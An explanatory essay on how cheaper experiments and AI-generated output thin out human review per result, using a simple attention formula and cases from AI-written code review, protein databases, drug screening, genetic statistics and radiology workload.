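# How cheaper experiments change how much human attention each AI result receives

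## What is human attention per result, and why might cheap experiments reduce it?

Organisations that produce scientific findings, software or medical scans usually have people check the output before anyone relies on it. For example, a journal sends a paper to referees, and a software team has a second programmer read a proposed change. Computers have made much of the work before the check cheaper, and AI systems that write code and run experiments are lowering its cost further, but the check still takes a person's time. Human attention per result is the amount of that time available for each result.

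A *result*, in this sense, is any output that someone may rely on, such as a finding, a code change or a scan report. Attention per result is

A = C / N

where C is review capacity, the total human time available for checking in a period, and N is throughput, the number of results in the same period. If N grows faster than C, A falls. A lower A need not mean worse checking, since reviewers may have had more time than they needed. Worse checking need not mean worse outcomes either, since the extra errors may be few or easy to undo.

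The economist Herbert Simon described the scarcity of attention in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, Simon argued, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He also observed that most of the cost of a newspaper is the reader's time, which a cheaper printing press does not reduce. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) applies the point to research, where an author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

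Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this with two cost curves in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the output can't fall below a minimum set by human time. Verification, rather than intelligence, therefore becomes the limit on growth in their model. This result is theoretical, and how expensive checking remains will differ a good deal between fields.

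### What the average hides

If twenty reviewers each have 10 hours a week for checking and 400 results arrive each week, they can spend 30 minutes on each result. Suppose cheaper experiments raise the number of results to 4,000 a week, and the organisation hires ten more reviewers. The reviewers would then have 300 hours a week instead of 200, but only 4.5 minutes for each result. That is 85% less time per result, even though total checking time rose by half.

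A is an average, so reviewers need not spend 4.5 minutes on every result. They could spend that long on each of the 4,000 results, or they could spend the old 30 minutes on 600 of them and never open the other 3,400. A is the same in both cases. The two arrangements differ in *coverage*, the share of results that at least one person reviews (100% against 15%), and *depth*, the time and effort that goes into each reviewed result (4.5 minutes against 30). If reviewers use all their hours and depth counts only minutes, A equals coverage times depth. Which arrangement misses fewer errors depends on how quickly a reviewer's chance of spotting an error rises with time, which A does not measure.

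Coverage and depth can also fall together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before they are merged into shared code. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the early-2025 baseline and the pool of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the remaining human review became less thorough. Yet the rates at which the company merged changes and later reversed them stayed stable. There was therefore no clear evidence that the drop in attention led to damage, although reversals are a crude measure that, according to the paper, misses many defects.

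Both quantities are hard to measure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in popular repositories. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so recorded coverage is a lower bound on actual coverage. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measure depth by the number of human review comments per line of code. This is better than comments per pull request when pull requests are getting longer, but it still leaves out code that reviewers read without commenting.

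A third property, *independence*, is whether the reviewer is someone other than the person or system that produced the result. Time that authors spend rereading their own work therefore should not count toward C. AI reviews can also lack independence. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received an AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (some had both). None of these reviews adds to human attention, and most are not independent even as machine checks.

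### From a lower price to more results

How much N grows when experiments get cheaper depends on the price elasticity of volume, e. Roughly, e is the percentage rise in volume that follows a 1% fall in price. If e is constant, N varies as price to the power −e, and a k-fold price cut multiplies N by k^e. Should capacity grow by a factor c over the same period, attention per result becomes

A × c / k^e

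which is a decline whenever k^e is larger than c. The table works this out for a tenfold price cut, starting from 400 results at 30 minutes each. The example above is the row for e = 1 with thirty reviewers.

| Elasticity e | Weekly results | Minutes each, 20 reviewers | Minutes each, 30 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 400 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 634 | 18.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 1,265 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
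| 1 | 4,000 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1.1 | 5,036 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

With thirty reviewers, the break-even elasticity is about 0.18. Discussions of cheap AI often focus on the Jevons paradox, in which a resource gets cheaper and people spend more on it in total. That requires e above 1, but attention per result starts falling at a much lower elasticity.

AI prices have fallen by much more than tenfold. AI companies charge by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall in under six years, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for an economy model that is as good or better. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that the price of GPT-4-class performance fell about 1,000-fold in two years. With a k of 1,000, even an elasticity of 0.16 triples the volume. However,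 the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, apparently because they moved to better models as the old ones got cheaper.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity e at about 1.1 by comparing companies that sold the same open model on the same day at different prices. They expect e to be substantially smaller for the whole market in the short run, because much of the 1.1 comes from customers switching between sellers. Over several years it could be larger, because firms take time to work out what to do with cheap AI.

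A natural experiment in the summer of 2026 has the same weakness. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports what happened on its AI model marketplace when OpenAI discounted two new models. Daily tokens rose 13.8-fold on the model whose discount reached 90% and 5.6-fold on the one whose discount reached 60%, which implies elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9. Usage of a sibling model launched the same day but kept at list price rose only 1.1-fold, so the discounts probably caused most of the jump. But about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from rival labs, and work that moves from one lab's model to another's doesn't give reviewers more to read.

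Token counts don't measure results either, since an agent can spend any number of tokens on a single finding. Counts of finished work show smaller increases. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. Compared with these increases and the tripling of pull requests at the company, the example's tenfold growth looks high for most places today. These figures also don't isolate the effect of price, since AI saves time as well as money.

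Cheaper experiments have reduced oversight before, in venture capital. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, founders of web companies could test an idea without buying servers. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, compared the industries that benefited with those that did not. The number of firms getting a first venture investment rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in the industries that benefited, and from 350 to about 450 in the others. Investors in the affected industries became 14% to 21% less likely to take a seat on a new company's board. More of these companies failed, but those that raised a second round had gained nearly 20% more in value than comparable firms in other industries. Investors had moved to backing many long shots with little supervision. That works for seed investments because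 the loss on each failure is small and the investor can walk away, but those conditions apply much less to an error such as a missed tumour.

### When attention need not fall

The simplest case is a small e, where nobody wants many more results, however cheap they are. In another case, something other than price limits the volume. Naito gives the example of AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, where volume follows a caseload that the hospital controls, so cheaper software does not bring in more patients.

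Checking can also be the limiting input. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical treatment of discovery with AI, considers a system that verifies every candidate it generates on a fixed budget. Suppose a candidate costs $10 to generate and $90 to check. Cutting the generation cost to $1 lowers the total from $100 to $91, so the same budget covers only about 10% more candidates, and each still gets its full check. Attention per result collapses only when whoever decides how much to produce does not also fund or do the checking. Simon's newspaper reader faces this situation, and a journal's referees and open-source maintainers largely do too.

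A single result can draw on many experiments. Bodkin and colleagues propose to audit "contributions", meaning units of research work that change an organisation's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. One contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Cheaper experiments can therefore be used to support each result better, with N unchanged. If the 4,000 outputs in the example were experiments that fed 400 reported results, ten for each, thirty reviewers would have 45 minutes per result, more than they started with.

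This only partly avoids the problem. A reviewer who wants to look at the runs behind the result again has only 4.5 minutes for each, and may never learn which runs the researchers left out. Naito distinguishes the number of items from the load per item, which is the time it takes to review one item properly. A result based on ten runs may well need more than 30 minutes of review. If so, reviewers can fall behind even while A stays constant.

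### What to do with the excess

If there is more work than people can review, an organisation can hire more people, let work wait, review faster, skip some items, delegate review to machines, or limit how much work comes in. Most organisations will do several of these at once, often without deciding to.

Hiring more reviewers is the obvious answer but an expensive one, since 4,000 results at 30 minutes each would take 200 reviewers. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), companies often budget for AI licences before the capacity to verify what the AI writes. It expects firms to redesign their checking and reserve people for high-risk changes, since they are unlikely to hire without limit. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity gives only 2.6 more years before the load exceeds it.

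Without enough new staff, the choice is between delay and thinner checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists both as likely effects of rising pull request volume. Thirty reviewers who spend 30 minutes on each result clear 600 a week, and their backlog grows by 3,400 every week. A queue can absorb a busy month but not a permanent excess. One practitioner article collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" Reviewers can clear the queue by checking each result less thoroughly or by skipping some results altogether. How bad skipping is depends on whether anyone chose which 3,400 to skip.

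Delegating some results to machines leaves people with fewer to review. For people to spend 30 minutes on each result they see, machines would have to handle 85% of the results alone. Nie and Ye (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter that rejects invalid solutions to hard problems while limiting the share of valid ones it discards. Compared with filters that take a vote, it cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% on average.

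Simon argued that such a machine saves attention only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. A filter that silently discards bad candidates passes this test, but an AI reviewer that adds a page of remarks to every code change may not, because someone has to read the remarks. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. That is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have adopted AI review first.

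The remaining option is to accept fewer results. Naito reports that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Unlike hiring, a cap slows the growth of the reviewers' workload. It also doesn't require anyone to judge the content first, but for that reason it turns away good work along with bad. In the example, thirty reviewers could still spend 30 minutes on each result if the organisation accepted 600 a week, but an organisation that bought AI to produce 4,000 is unlikely to accept that limit.

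## What happened to checking in biology when experiments became cheap?

Biologists have faced this problem for about thirty years. Reading one person's DNA cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by the late 2010s, and robots made it routine to test 100,000 chemicals against a drug target. Deciding what a gene does, or whether a chemical deserves more work, still took a specialist's time. Drug screeners and geneticists learned to limit false results even though people examined very few experiments closely. Many entries in protein databases, however, ended up with wrong labels.

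### Protein databases

An entry in a protein database pairs a sequence of amino acids with an annotation, a label for what the protein does. UniProt, a consortium of European and American institutes, maintains the largest general collection, UniProtKB, in two parts called Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. Trained biologists called curators add and evaluate the information in each Swiss-Prot entry, while software annotates the entries in TrEMBL (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). Curators can review an entry even if nobody has tested the protein in a laboratory. UniProt (2026) lists direct evidence that the protein exists for only 21% of Swiss-Prot entries, and for 67% the evidence is a resemblance to other proteins.

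| Date | Swiss-Prot (reviewed) | All of UniProtKB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2015 | about 548,000 | over 90 million |
| August 2020 | about 563,000 | 189 million |
| Mid-2024 | about 572,000 | 246 million |
| January 2026 | 574,627 | 203 million |
| November 2026 | 576,073 | about 141 million (estimate) |

TrEMBL makes up nearly all of the right-hand column. In January 2026 UniProt (2026) counted 202,556,314 TrEMBL entries, or about 350 for every reviewed one. The number has fallen since 2024 because UniProt has been moving redundant entries to an archive. The November estimate is the number of entries that Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, classed in January as due to stay.

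Swiss-Prot grew by 1,446 entries between January and November 2026. At that pace, curators would need about 75,000 years to review the remaining entries in even the smaller database. Counting only new entries somewhat understates their work, because they also update old ones. The November release included revised annotations for 506,048 entries, although many of these must have been bulk edits.

In *Manual curation is not sufficient for annotation of genomic databases* (2007), Baumgartner, Cohen and colleagues had already examined whether curators could catch up. They borrowed the found/fixed graph, which software engineers use to judge whether a program is ready for release. It shows the total number of bugs found and the total fixed over time, and a widening gap between the two lines means that the team is falling behind. The researchers treated a missing annotation as a bug and filling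 it in as a fix. In two large public databases, they found that manual curation would take far too long to finish even the most important laboratory species. At the pace of the time, it would never finish all the species already sequenced.

UniProt uses software to copy curators' work to other entries. One system sorts proteins into families and applies rules that transfer experimentally verified facts from well-studied members to unstudied ones. According to Bateman and colleagues, about 28.3 million UniProtKB entries were linked to a specific chemical reaction in 2024, and only 231,709 of these were reviewed. An hour of curation can so improve many more entries than the curator reads, provided the rules transfer the right facts to the right proteins.

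### How often the labels were wrong

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often sequences were mislabelled in 37 enzyme families whose chemistry was already well understood. The team collected 7,255 sequences labelled as members of these families from Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank NR (an archive of submitted sequences) and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways). To count as correctly labelled, a sequence had to match the general pattern of its superfamily, a broader group of related enzymes, and then the pattern of its specific family. It also had to contain the amino acids that the reaction needs and score high enough against a hand-built statistical model of the family.

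In the three databases that relied mainly on automated annotation, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% across the six superfamilies. Swiss-Prot's error rate was close to zero for most families. Laboratories later characterised 27 more of the proteins, and the method had classified 26 of them correctly, so the high error rates were probably not an artefact of the method.

The error rate also rose with time. Almost none of the relevant sequences deposited in GenBank NR in 1993 had a wrong label, but about 40% of those deposited in 2005 did. New labels had become less reliable on average, since growth in volume alone would not have raised the error rate. Schnoes and colleagues could not determine exactly why, because the archive doesn't record how submitters chose their labels.

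These figures don't apply to proteins in general, because the 37 families belong to superfamilies whose members look alike but catalyse different reactions, which makes them unusually easy to mislabel. Swiss-Prot also concentrates on the best-understood proteins, which are easier to annotate, and this partly explains its advantage over TrEMBL. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (2007) cites an earlier estimate that 33% to 43% of Swiss-Prot annotations contained errors, counting five types of annotation rather than just the enzyme's function.

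Comparing the same proteins before and after curation avoids the problem that one set of proteins may be easier than another. Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, did this for ten bacterial genomes in BioCyc, a collection of genome databases. Curators had renamed 6,753 of 26,126 proteins. The team examined 1,907 of the new names to tell substantive changes from stylistic ones. They estimated that curation had substantively changed the names of 13% of the proteins in an average genome, with a range of 5% to 23% across genomes.

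That 13% counts more than errors, because it includes proteins that previously had no stated function and labels that curators only made more precise. It probably also misses some errors, because curators could generally correct a label only if someone had published an experiment on the protein. BioCyc's own staff judged which changes were substantive. Each of these databases took between one month and one year of a person's time. Even at one month each, the more than 100,000 available bacterial genomes would take over 8,000 person-years.

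Less-studied proteins may be labeled less accurately. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reports laboratory tests of 122 sequences from a single enzyme class. The researchers combined the results with comparisons of sequence and structure, and inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class might be mislabeled. This is only one class, but it shows how unreliable labels can be when few people have reason to test them.

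### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose a laboratory shows that protein A carries out a certain reaction. Another group sequences protein B, finds that A is its closest match in the database, and labels B with the same function. Protein C resembles B, so it gets the same label, although it may differ enough from A to do something else. If each copying step has a 5% chance of adding an error that nobody corrects, about 60% of labels will still be right after ten steps.

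Schnoes and colleagues found a bacterial protein labelled as mandelate racemase, an enzyme that converts a molecule into its mirror image, but its sequence had the features of a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Another 11 very similar sequences carried the same label. When the researchers mapped similar proteins by date, they often found that a single early error was followed by a cluster of proteins with the same wrong label.

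Separate groups could in principle have produced these clusters by making the same misjudgement. A shared typing error is better evidence of copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 protein entries containing "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". 99 people are very unlikely to have made that slip independently.

Corrections spread much less easily than errors. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 sequences they had found mislabelled in GenBank NR. Submitters had corrected three of the labels, and a fourth sequence no longer had a stated function. The archive preserves what submitters sent, so its staff generally can't replace a bad annotation. Even if a submitter fixes one, the entries that copied it usually don't cite the original, so nobody knows which other entries need the same change.

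Copying also makes errors harder to notice. Caspi and colleagues describe an enzyme that releases urea but was listed in almost all databases as releasing ammonia. A biologist who checked several databases would have found that they agreed, but this was weak evidence because the databases were not independent.

### Cutting the number of entries

UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) announced that the database would keep fewer entries, retaining mainly reference proteomes. A proteome is the full set of proteins that a genome encodes, and a reference proteome is the one that best represents its species. UniProt will also keep all Swiss-Prot entries, and unreviewed entries with important extra evidence such as an experimentally determined structure.

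*A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* (Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes how reference proteomes are selected for each species. The bacterium *E. coli* alone had 1,629 proteomes to choose from. Software groups similar proteins within each species, then scores every proteome for completeness and for how much of the species' variety it covers. Existing reference proteomes get extra points so the selection doesn't change with every release. Out of 20,769 species, 162 had more than two reference proteomes, and curators reviewed those by hand.

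The number of proteins fell by 43%, while the number of species with a reference proteome rose by 34%. Based on the January and November figures in the table, Swiss-Prot's share of the database rose from about 0.28% to 0.41% with almost no extra reviewing. In the previous section's terms, UniProt raised coverage by reducing N.

Most users lose very little when the database drops the thousandth near-copy of an *E. coli* protein. But the software also excludes most genomes that researchers pieced together from environmental samples, and those often contain proteins found nowhere else. According to Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, only 23% of entries from archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) and 12.5% of those from viruses will stay. The rest remain in UniProt's archive, where an ordinary search doesn't find them. The cut makes the database easier to maintain partly by hiding entries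 from organisms that few people have examined.

### Drug screening

High-throughput screening begins with many more candidates than anyone intends to study closely. A robot puts a different compound into each test well of a plastic plate, which often has 384 small wells, and a detector measures whether the compound affects the target, for example by blocking an enzyme. Every plate also has positive control wells, which contain something known to produce the effect, and negative control wells, which contain only the solvent.

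The controls show whether the plate worked before anyone looks at the compounds. Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg introduced the usual measure, the Z-prime score, in 1999:

Z′ = 1 − 3 × (σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are the standard deviations of those readings, which measure how much they scatter. If the negative controls average 100 and the positive controls 20, each with a standard deviation of 5, Z′ is 1 − 30/80, or about 0.63. Screeners generally regard 0.5 or more as excellent. If the standard deviations doubled to 10, Z′ would fall to 0.25, and a laboratory might repeat the plate rather than interpret it.

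Researchers then set a hit threshold, commonly three standard deviations from the average of inactive wells. If the noise follows a bell curve, an inactive compound crosses the threshold in the relevant direction about 0.135% of the time. Suppose 100 of 100,000 compounds work and the screen detects 80 of them. The screen will also produce about 135 false hits, so 63% of the 215 hits will be false.

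Screeners then test all the hits again, which takes 215 wells instead of 100,000. If random noise caused the false hits, on average 0.2 of the 135 false hits will pass a second time, along with about 64 of the 80 real ones. A chemist who spends 30 minutes on each compound that passes both tests needs about 32 hours. Spending 30 minutes on every compound in the screen would take 50,000 hours.

Some errors, however, recur when the same test is repeated. Some compounds glow and distort the detector's reading, while others clump together and disable almost any protein. Laboratories therefore also run a counter-screen, which uses a different detection method or leaves out the target. They measure how the effect changes with dose and check that the well contained the compound listed on its label. Chemists then inspect the remaining compounds for structures known to cause false results and judge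 which compounds could become drugs.

People give almost no attention to each well in this system, but they can still give each serious candidate as much as they did when laboratories tested compounds by hand. The drawback is that the system misses some drugs. In the example, 20 working compounds fail the first test and another 16 fail the second, and no person ever looks at them. Companies can accept this because they need only a few good starting points. A database meant to describe every protein correctly can't discard difficult cases so easily.

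### Multiple testing

Geneticists had no plates with known answers, so they relied more on statistics. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Scientists traditionally accepted results with a p-value below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in twenty tests for a nonexistent effect gives a false alarm, which was tolerable when each test was a major undertaking. If a computer tests 100,000 genetic markers and none has an effect, about 5,000 will still pass.

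The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/100,000, or 5 × 10^-7, and the chance of one or more false hits is at most 5%. This is very strict for a researcher who wants a list of promising genes and can tolerate a few false ones.

In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false results among those reported. To use their procedure, a researcher first chooses an acceptable rate q and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher then finds the largest rank i for which

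p(i) ≤ (i / m) × q

and reports every result up to that rank. Suppose m is 100,000, q is 5%, and the last p-value to meet the condition is the 1,000th, at 0.0005. The researcher reports 1,000 results. Pure chance would put at most about 100,000 × 0.0005 = 50 false results below that cutoff, which is 5% of the list.

The threshold therefore loosens when the data contain many strong signals. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated ones, but only on average over many uses, so any particular list can contain a higher share of false discoveries. Also, m must count every test that was run. A team that runs 100,000 tests and enters only the best 1,000 into the procedure will report far too many false discoveries, and a reader who sees only the final list cannot tell.

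Geneticists settled on a fixed significance threshold of 5 × 10^-8 for studies that scan the whole genome. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so testing all the common ones amounts to roughly a million independent tests, and the threshold is 0.05 divided by a million.

Replication improved greatly around the time that such standards came in. *A Comprehensive Review of Genetic Association Studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) surveyed research from the earlier period, when most teams tested a few genes they already suspected. At least three studies had tested 166 of the reported links between a gene variant and a disease, and only 6 of those replicated consistently. Five years later, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium scanned about 500,000 markers in about 14,000 patients, each with one of seven diseases, and 3,000 healthy people. It found 24 associations at a significance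 threshold of 5 × 10^-7, where chance would produce about two across all seven diseases. Replication studies and earlier findings indicated that almost all of the 24 were real.

The stricter threshold was only part of the reason for the improvement. The consortium's samples were also much larger than those of most earlier studies, and leading journals had begun to expect replication in a second group of people before publication. Cheaper experiments made both easier, because the technology that multiplied the number of tests also made it affordable to run them on thousands of people. With the old, small samples, a strict threshold would mostly have produced no findings.

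Protein annotations were harder to check. A geneticist can calculate how many false signals to expect, and a screener can retest a compound using a few wells. No comparable calculation exists for a label copied from a similar protein, and confirming the label takes a laboratory experiment that is often specific to that enzyme. Curators could have estimated the error rate by checking a random sample, but they would not have learned which of the other labels were wrong.

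### Genetic variants of uncertain significance

Even from a well-replicated link between a variant and a disease, a doctor can't tell what a rare variant means for one patient. A laboratory that sequences a patient's genes sorts the variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. Under the widely used American guidelines of 2015, "likely" means more than 90% certainty. A variant goes into the uncertain class if the evidence is too thin or conflicts.

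ClinVar, a public archive at the US National Institutes of Health, collects these classifications. By late 2024 it held more than 3 million variants from over 2,800 organisations. Well over a million were of uncertain significance, more than in any other class. Panels of recognised experts had assessed fewer than 1% of all the variants.

Interpreting a genetic variant takes expertise because there are many kinds of evidence to weigh. A specialist considers how common the variant is among healthy people, whether affected family members carry it, what laboratory tests show, and how well the patient's symptoms fit the gene. Computer predictions count only as supporting evidence under the 2015 guidelines. Findings often can't be replicated cheaply, since a variant may occur in only one known family.

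Mersch and colleagues (2018) followed how one company classified genetic variants after testing about 1.45 million people for inherited cancer risk. Over roughly ten years, the company reclassified 7.7% of its distinct uncertain variants. Of those, 91% moved to benign or likely benign and about 9% to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. People with a variant in that 9% may have gone years without extra cancer screening or preventive surgery.

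A shortage of reviewers explains only part of this backlog. Reviewing a million variants at 30 minutes each would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people, which many countries could afford. But a second expert who looks at the same limited evidence will usually also conclude that the variant is uncertain.

New evidence is more useful, and for some genes it has become cheap. Findlay and colleagues (2018) edited 3,893 single-letter variants of *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, into human cells that die if the gene stops working, then sequenced the surviving cells to see which variants had disappeared. The variants covered about 96% of the possible single-letter changes in the regions they studied, and the researchers could check their results against variants that clinicians had already classified. The method gives experts strong evidence about thousands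 of variants at once, including some that have not yet been found in any patient. It works only where a broken gene has an effect researchers can measure in cells, and for many disease genes nobody has developed such a test.

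## Do radiologists make more errors when they have more to read?

Drug screeners and database curators leave most items unread, but radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, mostly can't, because a patient is waiting for each result. If the number of scans grows, a hospital has to hire more radiologists, let scans wait, or give each one less time. Experimental evidence suggests that radiologists miss more when they have to read at twice their normal speed. It is much less clear that rising volumes have forced them to read that fast, or that an ordinary busy day causes a similar increase in misses.

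### Time per scan and time per image

The best-known figures on radiologists' workload come from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues counted every CT and MRI scan there from 1999 to 2010 for *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging* (2015). Each scan produces a stack of images that show thin slices of the body. The researchers divided the number of images by the working time of the radiologists assigned to read them, assuming 255 days a year of eight uninterrupted hours. In 1999 a radiologist had to read 2.9 images a minute. By 2010 the figure was 16.1, or one image every three to four seconds.

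Radiologists report on whole scans rather than on each image, and the time available per scan barely changed even though the time per image fell sharply. In 1999 the average scan had 110 images, which at 2.9 images per minute gives about 38 minutes. In 2010 it had 640 images, which at 16.1 per minute gives about 40 minutes.

| Mayo Clinic, CT and MRI | 1999 | 2010 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
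| Scans | 84,409 | 147,336 | +75% |
| Images | 9.3 million | 94.3 million | about tenfold |
| Images per scan | 110 | 640 | 5.8-fold |
| Images per radiologist per minute | 2.9 | 16.1 | 5.6-fold |
| Seconds per image | 20.7 | 3.7 | −82% |
| Minutes per scan | 38 | 40 | +5% |

The clinic's staffing figures confirm this. According to Applied Radiology's *The radiologist's gerbil wheel*, daily reading assignments rose from 13 to 27 for CT and from 13 to 21 for MRI. Multiplying the assignments by the working minutes in a year and dividing by the number of scans gives 37.7 minutes per scan in 1999 and 39.9 in 2010, so Mayo's staffing grew slightly faster than its number of scans. McDonald and colleagues also found no significant trend in the number of scans per assignment.

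The average combines a rise in the time per CT scan with a fall in the time per MRI scan. The number of CT scans rose 68% while CT assignments more than doubled, so the time per scan grew by about 24%. The number of MRI scans rose 85% but MRI assignments rose only 62%, so the time per scan fell by about 13%.

Attention per result at Mayo therefore barely changed if N is the number of scan reports, but fell by more than four fifths if N is the number of images. For most purposes the scan is the better unit. A scanner that images a chest in 1 mm slices instead of 5 mm slices produces five times as many images of the same chest, and hospitals often reconstruct the same data from several angles. Radiologists scroll through the stack as if it were a film, and may skip whole series that aren't relevant to the patient's problem.

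Still, reading a scan in 2010 was a different task from reading one in 1999, because thinner slices revealed small abnormalities that older scanners missed, and the radiologist had to decide what to say about each one. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) defines workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. By that definition the workload at Mayo rose, and 40 minutes may have been less adequate in 2010 than 38 minutes was in 1999. Nobody measured how much harder the scans became, but a fivefold increase in difficulty seems very unlikely.

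The 38 and 40 minutes also measure the time available for each scan rather than the time spent reading it. In Britain, consultant radiologists spend only about 48% of their time reporting on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. If phone calls and meetings took up a growing share of the day at Mayo, the time spent reading each scan fell. McDonald said in AuntMinnie's *Flood of image data threatens to swamp radiologists* that a greater burden "can lead to more detection errors", but the study did not measure errors.

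### Workload since then

At one large Dutch hospital, the on-call radiology workload nearly quadrupled between January 2006 and January 2020, while the number of radiology staff on call stayed the same. Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, studied evenings, nights, weekends and holidays in each January of that period. They measured workload in relative value units, which weight each examination by the time, complexity and resources it needs. The total rose from 6,187 to 24,584 units.

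About half of that increase came between January 2006 and January 2007, when the number of examinations jumped from 1,253 to 2,980. Bruls and Kwee don't explain the jump. From 2007 to 2020 the workload rose by 62% even though the number of examinations fell by 8%, because doctors ordered fewer X-rays and two and a half times as many CT scans, which take much longer to read. Counting only examinations would have hidden this increase in work, while counting images at Mayo exaggerated the increase there. Bruls and Kwee did not measure errors, and on-call radiologists in the early years may have had time to spare.

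More recent American figures show little change in the average radiologist's workload. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes an analysis of 46 million examinations at about 170 sites. Volume grew 31% between 2018 and early 2024, while the number of working radiologists grew nearly 24%. Radiologists averaged 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end, but the average for the busiest quarter of them rose from 56.6 to 73.9. Part of that rise may come from radiologists moving between heavier and lighter workloads, since those who ended up in the least busy quarter had started at nearly 79 a day.

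Researchers disagree even on whether American demand for imaging is rising or falling. A 2026 article led by the Harvard economist David Cutler argued that declining use of imaging had let the country meet demand without more radiologists. The Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) replies that the article relied on data from 2003 to 2016, that CT and MRI use has grown substantially since then, and that workload, measured in relative value units, has reached record highs.

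In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reports that complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, increased by an average of 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the number of consultant radiologists grew by 3.9% a year. If consultants had read all these scans without changing their hours, the time spent on each scan would have fallen by about 9% over the five years. The actual fall was probably smaller, because hospitals more than doubled their spending on outsourcing and temporary cover between 2021 and 2025, to £362 million. The College puts the shortage of consultants at 32%. Three quarters of departments use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload.

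Much of the excess work waits in queues. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that nearly one million scan results in England took longer than a month in 2025. In the United States, the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose 27% from 2023 to 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). A queue lets radiologists spend as much time on each scan as before, but a correct report can arrive too late. About four fifths of the heads of British radiology departments told the Royal College of Radiologists that they knew of patients who had deteriorated because of delays caused by staff shortages.

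### Reading at double speed

The most direct test of whether less time means more errors is a small 2015 experiment. Researchers chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, sorted them into four levels of difficulty, and timed five senior radiologists to find their normal speed. Each radiologist then read 12 randomly assigned scans at that speed and 12 others, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed.

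At normal speed, the five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 readings, or 10%. At double speed they made 16 in 60, or 27%, and four of the five did worse. If we treat the 60 readings at each speed as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and five radiologists are too few to represent the profession.

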